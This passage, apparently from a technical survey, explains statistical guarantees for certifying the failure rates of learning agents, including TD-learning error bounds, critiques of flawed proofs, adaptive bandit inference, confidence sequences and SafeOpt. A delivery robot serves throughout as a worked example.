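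For a single run, the proof uses the weights from m steps earlier, which are nearly independent of the current transition. The weights have moved by at most mαG since then, so the bias in an update is of order mαG². This argument requires a limit on the size of an update, but updates grow with the weights. Bhandari and colleagues therefore add a projection step, which scales the weights back whenever their length exceeds a radius R. R must be at least the length of θ*, which the learner doesn't know.

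The delivery robot example uses one indicator feature per state, weights that start at zero, and a million transitions. The i.i.d. bound on the mean squared error is about 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of one percentage point. The single-run bound is 226, even if R is set to the true length of θ*, although the values being estimated are near 0.02. The mixing term accounts for a factor of about 2,000 in the gap between the two bounds. Another factor of about 1,100 comes mostly from using G² in place of the actual noise, which is small because failures are rare. If θ* is unknown, the paper's general formula for a sufficient radius gives R = 20,000, while the true length is 0.024.

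Even the i.i.d. figure is not a certificate, because it bounds only the expected error. By Markov's inequality, a bound with 95% confidence is 20 times larger in squared error, which raises the typical error to 4.4 percentage points. This is still an average over states, and the robot spends only 1% of its time in the failing state, so the error there could be ten times as large. Where the features cannot represent the true values, θ* is itself wrong, by up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, a factor of about 7 for γ = 0.99.

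### Bounds without a projection

Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning*, removed the projection for a constant step size α. They track a weighted squared distance from θ* that shrinks on average under the stationary distribution, and they bound each update in terms of the current size of the weights instead of a fixed limit. Their bound on the expected squared error has one term that decays exponentially and one of order αm, where m is now the time the Markov chain takes to come within α of its stationary distribution. The bound holds only if αm is small enough.

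They also show that with a constant step size, the long-run error does not have exponentially decaying tails. Suppose each update multiplies an error by 1.1 with probability 1/4 and by 0.9 with probability 3/4, then adds a little independent noise. The average factor is 0.95, so the error tends to shrink, but the 14th power of the factor averages 1.12, so the 14th moment of the error grows without limit. Large errors are therefore more common than under a normal distribution, which matters for a certificate with a very small δ.

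*A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mitra, 2024) gives a shorter proof that replaces the projection with induction. If the expected squared error has stayed below some B so far, the bias from correlated data adds at most a term of order α²mB to its next value. When α is small enough, the ordinary pull towards θ* outweighs this term, so the next value is also below B.

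"Small enough" means α ≤ ω(1 − γ)/(Cm), where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix and C is a constant of at least 8. Mitra notes that choosing this step size requires knowing the mixing time, as in the other analyses without a projection. The projected version requires a limit on θ* instead. For the robot, ω is 0.01, the share of time it spends failing, and the condition caps α at around 10⁻⁸. At that step size, the initial error takes hundreds of billions of steps to fade. A tester with only a clean run cannot calculate this cap, because such a run does not reveal the mixing time.

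*Improved High-Probability Bounds for the Temporal Difference Learning Algorithm via Exponential Stability* (Samsonov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that holds at a stated confidence level, as a certificate requires. The algorithm keeps one transition in every q, where q is proportional to the mixing time. At 95% confidence and a million steps, the robot's learner would keep one transition in 892, or about 1,100. Even without constants, the bound on the value error is about 1,500, because it contains the factor 1/((1 − γ)ω), which is 10,000 here. Such bounds show how the error scales with the data, but they are far too loose to certify a rare failure.

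### Two proofs that failed

Before Bhandari and colleagues, Korda and Prashanth (2014) announced a finite-time bound for a single run in *On TD(0) with function approximation*. They claimed an error of order 1/√n after n steps, both in expectation and with high probability, and presented it as an advantage that they did not assume fast mixing. The earlier *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (Prashanth, Korda and Munos, 2013) covered a learner that draws transitions at random from a stored batch. The two papers appeared at conferences in 2015 and 2014 respectively, without their full proofs.

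In 2017, Lakshmi Narayanan and Szepesvári, in *Finite Time Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, examined the longer versions and found that the proofs did not establish the results. They concluded that the results, if true, would need completely new proofs, but they did not show that the theorems were false.

Their objection to the single-run proof concerns what Korda and Prashanth call the mixing error. Each update multiplies the weights by a random matrix aₙ. The mixing error εₙ is the expected value of aₙ given the past, minus its expected value under the stationary distribution. At one point the proof has a random matrix A, of norm at most C, on either side of εₙ, and uses the inequality

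E[θᵀAᵀεₙAθ | s₀] ≤ C² · θᵀE[εₙ | s₀]θ

A and the mixing error εₙ are generally correlated, because both depend on the states already visited. This step would be reasonable if they were independent.

Lakshmi Narayanan and Szepesvári show that the inequality fails by starting the chain in its stationary distribution, which the theorem allows. The mixing error then averages to zero, so the right-hand side is zero. They choose A proportional to εₙ, which makes the left-hand side the expected value of a cubic expression in εₙ, and this can easily be nonzero. One of the original authors confirmed to them that the step was unjustified.

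The delivery robot gives a version with plain numbers. If it is failing now, its chance of failing at the next step is 97.02 percentage points above the long-run rate of 1%. If it is safe now, the chance is 0.98 points below that rate. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these deviations cancel exactly:

0.01 × 0.9702 − 0.99 × 0.0098 = 0

Let A be 1 when the robot is failing and 0 when it is safe. Only the first term is nonzero, and the average is 0.0097, but the inequality requires it to be at most zero. Starting in the stationary distribution makes the deviations cancel on average, but they still depend on the past. Bhandari and colleagues also assume a stationary start and still need the look-back argument to bound the bias.

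The two papers also have faults unrelated to correlated data. In the batch paper, an expansion of a matrix product has the wrong cross terms. The single-run paper has an expectation over one transition that contains the transition matrix twice, and an unexplained factor of (1 − β)² in a denominator (β is the discount factor there). Its high-probability bounds also relied on an unstated projection.

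More seriously, the batch paper wrongly assumed that a property of the whole batch holds for every sample from it. The proof requires the average of the matrices φ(φ − βφ′)ᵀ, where φ and φ′ are the features before and after a transition, to stay bounded away from zero after any number of draws. This fails if the first draw has φ = βφ′, because its matrix is then zero.

Prashanth and colleagues issued a corrected version of the batch paper in January 2020, which they say addresses the report's comments. It assumes directly that the matrix for the full batch is positive definite and states openly that it uses a projection. Without a projection, it proves a bound only in expectation. It also excludes single-run TD learning from its scope. Prashanth returned to that case in a 2023 paper with Patil and others. According to Samsonov and colleagues, that paper drops data to reduce the correlation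 and uses a projection for its high-probability bounds.

### When the policy changes during learning

All these bounds are for a fixed policy. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) estimates a value for each action in each state and uses those estimates to choose its actions. Every update therefore changes the policy that produces the next transition, so there is no single stationary distribution for the data to approach.

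Zou, Xu and Liang published a finite-sample analysis of SARSA with linear features in 2019. It assumes that every policy the learner might use mixes at a uniform rate, and that the policy changes smoothly with the weights. The look-back argument uses both conditions to compare the real run with an imaginary one in which the policy has been frozen for the last m steps. By the first condition, the current state of the imaginary run depends little on its starting state. By the second, if a unit change in the weights changes the action probabilities by at most L, then i steps after the freeze the two policies differ by at most iLαG. Over m steps these differences add up to about m²LαG/2, which is small when the step size α is small.

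A policy that always picks the action with the best estimate is not smooth. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors, with estimated failure chances of 2.00% and 2.01%. A change of 0.02 percentage points in one estimate can make it always take the other corridor. If it instead chooses at random, with odds that depend exponentially on the difference between the estimates divided by one percentage point, the same change shifts the probability of either choice by at most half a percentage point.

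Uniform mixing may be harder to ensure, because it must also hold for bad policies that the agent tries only briefly. A single policy that leaves the robot in a corner for thousands of steps raises m for the whole analysis. The result also bounds the distance to a limit at which the policy and its estimates agree, so it does not certify the policies that the agent follows while approaching that limit.

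### Replay buffers

Q-learning also estimates action values, but its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. Deep Q-networks (DQN) represent these values with a neural network and store past transitions in a replay buffer. Each update uses a small random sample from the buffer, called a minibatch, so successive updates don't follow the order in which the transitions were collected.

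Sampling stored transitions at random removes correlation between updates but adds no information about the environment. In the corrected batch analysis by Prashanth and colleagues, a learner makes n updates from T stored transitions. One part of its error comes from the features, one shrinks like 1/√T, and one shrinks like 1/√n. More replay reduces only the last. If the delivery robot's buffer holds 10,000 steps without a failure, all the rewards in it are zero, and replaying them drives the learner's estimate of the chance of failure toward zero. The bound also measures error only at the states in the stored run, and extending it to other states requires the process to mix fast.

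Replay can still make better use of the data than dropping most of it. In 2020, Nagaraj and others studied least-squares regression on data from a Markov chain. Samsonov and colleagues report that Nagaraj's group proved that dropping data is optimal in the worst case, where the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the mixing time. But for a more structured process, a Gaussian autoregression, the group found that a replay-based method has a lower error.

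### Deep Q-learning under τ-mixing

Most analyses of DQN treat the replayed transitions as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, instead assume that the points in a minibatch are τ-mixing, a weaker condition than β-mixing. The coefficient is

τ(k) = E[ sup over h of |E[h(Z_{t+k}) | past] − E[h(Z_{t+k})]| ]

where Z is a state and action, and h ranges over functions that change by no more than the distance between two points. Unlike β(k), this coefficient ignores future events that depend only on minute differences between points.

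The coefficients τ(k) and β(k) can differ greatly. Suppose a process starts with a random number between 0 and 1, and each step halves the current number and adds either 0 or ½, depending on a coin toss. After k steps, the starting number affects the current one by at most 2^(−k), so τ(k) quickly approaches 0. But the binary digits of the current number still contain the starting number exactly, so β(k) is 1 for every k. For the two-state delivery robot, whose states are a distance of 1 apart, the two coefficients are equal.

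Halgryn and colleagues prove that a minibatch is at least as weakly dependent as the run if the sampler keeps the transitions in order and never repeats one. Standard DQN sampling, which can draw the same transition twice, does not meet this condition. They then bound the gap between the values of the best possible policy and those of the learned one. Up to logarithms, the rates for samples of n transitions are

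i.i.d.: n^(−s/(2s+d))
τ-mixing: n^(−s/(2s+2d))

where s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned and d its effective number of dimensions. With s = 2 and d = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in the i.i.d. case and 64 times as much under τ-mixing.

The paper attributes the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but it estimates that size as n/log n, which would slow the rate only by logarithmic factors. The larger slowdown arises because the proof squares a measure of the network's complexity. Without the square, the same calculation gives the i.i.d. rate. The slower rate may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to the data, especially since Ziemann and colleagues removed a similar slowdown for many classes of models.

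In experiments on three standard simulated tasks, Halgryn and colleagues estimated the dependence in runs of trained agents and in minibatches collected during training. Dependence in the runs decreased with time, but slowly in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. In minibatches drawn as contiguous blocks, it fell roughly exponentially in all three tasks but did not disappear.

The theorem also requires the noise in the learning targets to be independent of the state. This is false for the delivery robot, because the next step is less predictable in one state than in the other. And because the theorem compares the learned policy with the best one, it bounds the chance of failure only if we already know how often the best policy fails.

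It also assumes that a single fixed policy filled the buffer. DQN collects data with a policy that changes as it learns, so the buffer mixes transitions from many versions of the agent. Halgryn and colleagues leave this case open and note that it would require controlling both the shift between policies and the dependence over time.

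## Confidence intervals from data chosen by a bandit algorithm

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a result only for the arm it picked. A delivery robot faces this problem if it chooses among three routes to the same door, always starts from the same place, and learns only about the route it takes. Each route has a fixed chance of failure, whatever happened on earlier trips. The data therefore lack the correlation that a slowly changing state would cause, but the robot's choice of route still depends on earlier results.

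The experiments below use three common algorithms. An ε-greedy agent picks an arm at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the arm with the best average so far. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average and takes the arm with the largest total. The bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm.

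### Why the average is biased

An agent tosses a fair coin, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and tosses it a second time only if the first result was 1. The error of each toss is its result minus the true mean of 0.5.

| Results | Probability | Average | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0 |

The expected average is 0.375, although the coin is fair and nobody has discarded any results, because a low first result is the only one recorded, while a high one is averaged with a second toss.

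The sum of the errors still has mean zero, because the second toss, if it happens, has an expected error of zero given the first. The errors are therefore martingale differences. The bias appears only when the sum is divided by the number of tosses, which is random and tends to be larger when the results are good. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) starts from an exact identity for this bias. If N is the number of draws from an arm and X̄ is their average, the bias of X̄ is −Cov(N, X̄)/E[N]. For the coin, the covariance is 0.1875 and E[N] is 1.5, which gives −0.125.

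Sample means are also biased downwards for any agent that returns to arms that have done well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, under natural conditions on how the agent collects data. In a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments with promising early results, the average observed effect of each treatment understates its true effect.

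The direction of the bias in recorded failure rates depends on whether the algorithm is used to avoid failures or to find them. A robot that prefers routes with few failures records failure rates that are too high on average, so a safety certificate based on them errs toward caution. When a tester uses a bandit algorithm to search for failures, the algorithm returns to the kinds of test that have produced them, so the recorded rates are too low on average and the certificate tends to understate the risk.

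### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Let X_t be 1 if the agent fails in round t and 0 otherwise, and let p_t be its chance of failing in that round given everything it has observed so far. The value of p_t can change whenever the policy does, but the error p_t − X_t always has mean zero given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the average of such errors:

P( (1/n) · Σ(p_t − X_t) ≥ w ) ≤ e^(−2nw²)

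The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for independent results, so with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the width is again 0.039. The bound now applies to the average of the p_t, which is the average risk of the policies the agent ran.

The proof changes only at the step that used independence. For martingale differences, one takes the expectation one round at a time, using the process

M_n = exp( λ · Σ(p_t − X_t) − nλ²/8 )

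Given the first n − 1 results, only the last error is random. Hoeffding's lemma bounds its contribution by e^(λ²/8), and the second term in the exponent cancels this. The expected value of M_n given the past is therefore at most M_{n−1}, which makes M a supermartingale. M starts at 1, so its mean never exceeds 1, and Markov's inequality with λ = 4w gives the bound.

Textbooks often state the inequality for errors between −c and c, with the exponent −nw²/(2c²). Using c = 1 here would double the width to 0.077. The sharper form holds because, given the past, each error lies in an interval of length 1.

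### Repeated looks and Ville's inequality

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance. Testers often check the results as they come in and stop when the results look favorable, and an ordinary confidence interval then no longer has its stated coverage. If the results are normally distributed and a tester computes a two-sided 95% interval at each of several equally spaced looks, the probability that at least one interval misses the true mean is 14% for five looks and 19% for ten.

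If the looks continue forever, a miss is certain. Suppose each look comes after a hundred times as much data as the one before. Then 99% of the data at each look are new, so the looks are nearly independent, and each has a 5% chance of a miss. After 14 such looks, the chance of at least one miss is about one half.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) defines it as a series of intervals with at most probability α that any of them misses the true value. The tester can therefore look after every result and stop for any reason.

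The main tool for building these confidence intervals is Ville's inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and never gets better than fair odds has at most one chance in twenty of ever holding £20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching £20 and leave with more than £1 on average.

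Markov's inequality limits M_n at one chosen n, while Ville's limits it at all n together. With confidence 1 − δ, the average risk is therefore below the observed failure rate plus

ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8

at every n at once. With λ = 0.155, this width is 0.039 at n = 1,000, the same as Hoeffding's. A tester who plans for 1,000 rounds thus gets validity at all other times for nothing, but the limit is loose at those other times. Averaging M_n over many values of λ gives another supermartingale and a more even width. If the weights on λ follow a normal distribution, the width is

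(1/n) · √( (n + s)/4 · ln( (n + s)/(sδ²) ) )

where s is a positive number chosen in advance. The table uses δ = 0.05 and s = 128.

| Rounds so far | Hoeffding, valid at that time only | Ville with λ = 0.155 | Ville with averaged λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

A tester could instead plan ten looks at the data and divide δ among them. The width at 1,000 rounds would then be 0.051, slightly more than the 0.048 for an interval that allows a look after every round.

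The zero-failure rule also extends to data that the agent chose. Let p_t be the probability of failure in round t, given the earlier rounds. The proof uses a process that starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p_t) after each clean round and drops to 0 at the first failure. Its expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the sum of the p_t stays below ln 20, or about 3.0, for as long as the record is clean. After 1,000 clean rounds, the average risk per round is therefore below 0.3%, just as with independent trials, and the tester may stop at any point. The argument covers a single run, so it does not apply to a tester who starts over after each failure.

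A confidence sequence can also bound the failure rate of a single arm. Bibaut and Kallus point out that successive draws from one arm are i.i.d. and that the algorithm affects only their number. Choosing between arms is therefore the same problem as choosing when to stop. If the tester divides δ among the arms, the width formula applies with n as the number of draws from that arm.

### Self-normalised bounds

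When there are many arms, treating each one separately wastes data. Suppose that a short list of d features a describes each route (its length, the number of doors and so on), and that the expected result is aᵀθ*, with the same unknown weights θ* for all routes. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, bound the error of the regularised least-squares estimate θ̂ for this model. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times at once,

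√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ R · √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / s^d) ) + √s · S

Here V is s times the identity matrix plus the sum of aaᵀ over all rounds, and S is an upper bound on the length of θ*. The noise must have mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. For results between 0 and 1, R can be ½.

The matrix V measures how much data the agent has collected in each direction of the feature space. The bound is called self-normalised because it scales the error by this amount, which is random and depends on the agent's choices. The lane robot's estimate of its coefficient a, which is a ratio of two random sums, is a similar case. When there is a single feature that always equals 1 and R = ½, the first term of the bound becomes the averaged-λ formula above. The general proof averages over vectors λ in the same way.

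The self-normalised bound widens as d grows. For ten unrelated arms with 100 draws each, its first term with s = 1 gives a width of 0.36 per arm, while ten separate confidence sequences that share the same δ give 0.19. The self-normalised bound is more useful when five features describe a thousand routes, because it then covers routes the robot has never taken, if the linear model is correct. Gaussian-process bounds, which SafeOpt uses, extend the idea to functions that no short list of features can describe.

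### How far ordinary intervals miss

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) starts with a mild case in which two arms give normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. For the first half of T rounds, the experimenter picks each arm with probability 50%. In the second half, the arm with the higher average reward gets 90% of the rounds. Over a million simulated trials, the sample mean of the first arm was biased downwards.

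For large T, the bias is −0.27/√T, which is between 15% and 22% of a standard error, depending on which arm did better in the first half. A two-sided 95% interval still covers the true mean 95% of the time, because the extra misses on one side exactly offset the shortfall on the other. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an error rate of 5.6% in one direction and 4.4% in the other. Safety certificates are one-sided, so this cancellation does not help them.

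Wang, Chen and Lu find the same pattern for UCB1. Their theorem gives the size of the bias when the number of rounds, T, is large. The bias is negligible for an arm if it is the only best arm, but not for arms that tie for best. With three tied arms, normal rewards with a standard deviation of 0.99 and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives an error rate of 6.8% for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 10,000 rounds, the rate is still 6.6%, because the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks like 1/√(ln T). The errors in a two-sided test again cancel to first order.

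If a tester uses UCB1 to search for failures and several kinds of test are equally good at producing them, an ordinary 95% upper limit on their failure rate is too low more than 5% of the time. This error is dangerous because it makes the agent seem safer than it is. The effect is smaller than in the example because a result of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. For a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives 5.9%, although the theorem behind it covers only normal rewards.

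More exploration reduces the bias but loses more reward. In the same family of algorithms, doubling the exploration bonus halves the bias, measured in standard errors, and quadruples the reward lost to inferior arms. An arm that is clearly worse than the best has at least as large a bias, also in standard errors, as an arm tied for best whose rewards have the same variance. The worse arm also gets far fewer draws, so its interval is much wider.

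UCB1 is a favourable case because the share of rounds it gives each arm settles at a predictable value. Thompson sampling's shares are not predictable in this way when arms are tied, since early luck can determine which arm it favours for the rest of the run. Hadad and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with three arms for up to 100,000 rounds, repeating each setting 100,000 times. When the arms were equal or nearly equal, ordinary intervals around the sample mean showed "severe under-coverage". When the arms were far apart, the bias was smaller, because the algorithm abandoned the worst arm so early that most of that arm's roughly 50 draws came before the results had much influence.

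Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, studied agents that see some information, called a context, before each choice. They turned 57 public classification datasets into bandit problems in which the agent earns a reward for picking the right label. An ε-greedy agent collected 10,000 rounds of data, and the researchers then used several methods to compute 95% confidence intervals for the value of four other policies. Their new method, CADR, had better coverage than all five alternatives, and the standard doubly robust estimator came second. CADR's advantage over it was largest when the evaluated policy differed from the one that had collected the data, or when the reward model was poor.

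The experiment is a hard test because its exploration rate, 0.01 · t^(−1/3), adds up to only about seven random choices in 10,000 rounds, which leaves very little data for estimating the value of a very different policy. With 64 repetitions per dataset, a coverage rate near 95% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so the study can detect large failures of coverage on a single dataset but not small ones.

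### Three kinds of repair

Dividing each reward from an arm by e_t, the probability with which the algorithm chose that arm, removes the bias for the same reason that importance weights do. The variance of each term is then proportional to 1/e_t. In the two-stage trial, e_t is 0.9 or 0.1 for the second half, depending on chance results in the first half, so the total variance is unpredictable and the estimate isn't normally distributed. One repair is to multiply each term by √e_t, which makes every round contribute equally to the variance and restores the normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues prove this for a family of such weights, and intervals based on them had roughly correct coverage in their simulations. CADR extends the method to agents that use a context, where the right weights also depend on the context and have to be estimated from earlier rounds.

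Reweighting requires a record of every e_t, and these probabilities must not fall too fast. It fails for UCB1, which picks its arm deterministically, so e_t is always 0 or 1. *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2017) introduces W-decorrelation, which needs only coarse information about how the agent collected the data. It replaces the bias with extra variance. In a comparison by Hadad and colleagues, both methods had correct coverage, but W-decorrelation had much higher variance.

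Confidence sequences need no record of the probabilities and work with any algorithm, including UCB1. They require a bound on the results or on their variability, which holds automatically when each result is a failure or a success. Their main drawback is that the intervals are wide. The table gives the half-width of each method's 95% intervals for the two-stage trial with 1,000 rounds and a known variance of 1. In this trial, the arm that led after the first half gets about 700 draws and the other about 300.

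| Method | Valid when | Leading arm | Other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | choices ignore earlier results | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Division by e_t alone | probabilities settle down | 0.077 | 0.152 |
| Division by e_t, weights √e_t | end date is fixed, sample is large | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| Confidence sequence (s = 64) | always, given a bound on the noise | 0.115 | 0.177 |

Reweighting with √e_t makes intervals only 1% to 7% wider, while using the confidence sequence makes them about 55% wider. Bibaut and Kallus describe a compromise that approximates the running sum of errors by Brownian motion and guarantees coverage only after some starting time. It is narrower than the confidence sequence but, like reweighting, is exact only in the limit of large samples.

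For rare failures, the confidence sequence is the better choice even though it is wider than an interval based on the normal distribution. An arm with no failures in 300 draws has an estimated variance of zero, so the normal interval shrinks to a single point and would certify a failure rate of exactly zero. The confidence sequence avoids this error because its bounds hold at every sample size.

The last kind of repair uses simulation. Bibaut and Kallus explain a procedure from 1990 for results that are 0 or 1. The procedure simulates the whole experiment many times with the same algorithm for every possible combination of failure rates, and keeps the combinations under which the observed result would not be surprising. This accounts for the true distribution of the estimate, whatever its shape, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of arms. Three arms with failure rates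 in steps of one percentage point give about a million combinations.

### Average risk and the latest policy

Suppose a robot takes a safe route for 900 trips, then discovers a faster one that fails 20% of the time and takes it for the next 100. It will fail on about 20 of the 1,000 trips. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound then gives an upper limit of 2% + 3.9%, or 5.9%, on the average risk. This limit is correct, because the average risk is 2%, but the robot's current policy fails 20% of the time, which is more than three times the limit.

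A record with no failures has the same weakness. After 1,000 rounds without a failure, the average risk is below 0.3%, but if the robot adopted its current policy only ten rounds ago, those ten rounds alone could not rule out a failure rate of 26%.

The average failure rate over the 1,000 rounds is the right quantity if the robot picks one of those rounds at random before each future trip and follows the policy it had in that round. It then fails 2% of the time, and the certificate applies. This is an unusual way to use a robot, and it requires keeping every old version of the policy. The robot must also make a new pick for each trip, because if it kept one pick for good, it would have a one in ten chance of always using the policy that fails 20% of the time.

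If the risk never rises during learning, the latest policy is at least as safe as the average one. This condition may nearly hold for an agent that learns to avoid failures, but there is no reason to expect it if the agent learns to be fast and failures are recorded only for the certificate.

With a short list of arms, the tester can certify the current policy directly. Each arm's failure rate is fixed, so its old draws remain valid evidence, and the tester can average the arms' limits, weighted by the current policy's probabilities. Suppose the robot failed in 20 of 100 draws of its faster route. A confidence sequence tuned to that number of draws, with δ split between the two routes, gives a loose upper limit of about 36% for a robot that now takes only this route. A controller that maps camera images to motor commands has no such list of arms, because each update changes its behaviour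 in many situations at once and it may never see the same image twice.

In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate the average reward per round that a learning algorithm would earn over a run started from scratch in the same environment. They fit a simulator to the recorded data, run the algorithm in it 20,000 times, and calculate how errors in the fitted arms would change the estimate. The algorithm can be a black box, but the policy that collected the data must keep trying every arm.

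The tests used 90% intervals and runs of 500 rounds, with 1,000 repetitions of each setting. In one setting, Thompson sampling chose among three arms with success rates of 35%, 50% and 60%. Another setting used runs of 250 rounds and success rates from a trial of payments for answering telephone surveys in Uganda. The simulation method had reliable coverage in every setting, while the coverage of standard methods was often well below 90%. The simulation method's intervals were generally wider when a learning algorithm had collected the data. The version with a proof for such data makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide for three arms with binary results.

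For the delivery robot, this method would estimate how often a new robot fails over its first 1,000 trips, including those when it is still learning. That figure could help an operator decide whether to buy more robots that learn this way. If most of them discovered the faster route as late as the first one did, the estimate would be close to 2%, even though each robot that discovered the route would fail on one trip in five from then on.

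## SafeOpt and safe exploration with Gaussian processes

Engineers often tune a machine by trying settings and measuring the results. If some settings can break the machine or hurt someone, they have to find a good one without trying any of those. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm for this task, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and tested it on film recommendation and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Others have since used it to tune robot controllers.

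Each setting x on a finite list has an unknown average score f(x), and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. A trial of x returns f(x) plus noise. The engineer starts with at least one setting known to be safe. SafeOpt certifies with confidence 1 − δ that every setting it tries in the whole run is safe. Because safety depends on the average score, a single reading below h does not count as a failure.

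A bandit algorithm normally learns about an arm by pulling it, but in safe exploration a pull could cause an accident. The algorithm must therefore judge untried settings from the results of similar ones. As Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, this is impossible without some restriction on f, because f could otherwise take any value at an untried setting.

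### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores of two settings. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which is 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for settings several length scales ℓ apart. After t trials with results y, the model's mean and variance at x are

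μ(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here K_t is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried setting, and λ is the noise variance.

Suppose a robot has one steering setting, the model has a length scale of 1 and λ = 0.01, and the safety threshold for the score is 0. The engineer knows that setting 0 is safe, tries it, and gets a score of 2. The model's mean at 0 is then 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One unit away, the mean is 1.20 and the standard deviation is 0.80. SafeOpt now repeats four steps.

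1. It computes the band μ ± βσ at every setting, and intersects it with all earlier bands so that the limits only tighten. With β = 3, the lower limit at setting 0 is 1.68.
2. It extends the safe set, using a known limit L on how much f can change per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant). A new setting joins if the lower limit at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between them, is still at least h. With L = 2, every setting within 0.84 of 0 joins.
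3. It looks for two kinds of candidate in the safe set. Some could be the best setting, because their upper limit is at least as high as every lower limit. Others could enlarge the safe set if their trial went well.
4. It tries the candidate with the widest band. For the robot, this is a setting at the edge of the safe set, 0.84 away from the first trial.

If the band contains f at every setting and after every trial, every trial is safe. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt also comes close to the best setting it can reach, given enough trials. It cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. Both guarantees require β to be large enough for the band to contain f.

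### What the width has to cover

The proofs assume that f is a fixed function with bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which limits how irregular f can be. This space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is ΣΣ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), so if k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3.

The norm grows quickly as f changes faster relative to the length scale. A function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another needs a norm of at least 2.25 if the settings are one length scale apart, and at least 20 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart. A function that equals 1 at both of the closer settings can have a norm of about 1.

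The error of the mean at x has two parts. The first is the error that would remain if the readings had no noise, and it is at most σ(x) times the norm of f, whichever settings the algorithm tried. The second is a weighted sum of the noise, Σ wᵢεᵢ, with weights w = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x). Chowdhury and Gopalan, in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), bound both parts at every setting and after every trial at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is never more than β_tσ(x), where

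β_t = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper bound on the norm of f and covers the first part of the error. R limits the tails of the noise, as it did for linear bandits. γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K/λ) can take for the number of trials so far. With λ = 1, this expression is 1.5 for twenty trials of a single setting and 6.9 for one trial each of twenty settings so far apart that a trial of one gives no information about the others. The formula requires λ to be at least 1, and later versions of the bound allow smaller values. The kernel above corresponds to infinitely many features, so Chowdhury and Gopalan use γ where the linear bound uses the number of features.

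The bound holds even when the algorithm uses past data to choose each setting x_t, because it fixes x_t before the noise ε_t occurs. Given the past, ε_t still has mean zero, so the noise terms are martingale differences. Neiswanger and Ramdas use the same fact in their confidence sequence for f. Noise that persists between trials would break the argument. For example, if a wet floor lowers the robot's scores for a whole afternoon, then after one low reading, the next is likely to be low too.

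### Implementations with a constant β

The original paper used an older and much wider band. For a function of norm 10, with γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and 20 trials, its formula multiplies σ by about 810, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplies it by 14.6 if R = 1. Even with a multiplier of 20, the lower limit at the robot's first setting in the example would fall just below the threshold, and the robot would have to repeat that setting until the band narrowed.

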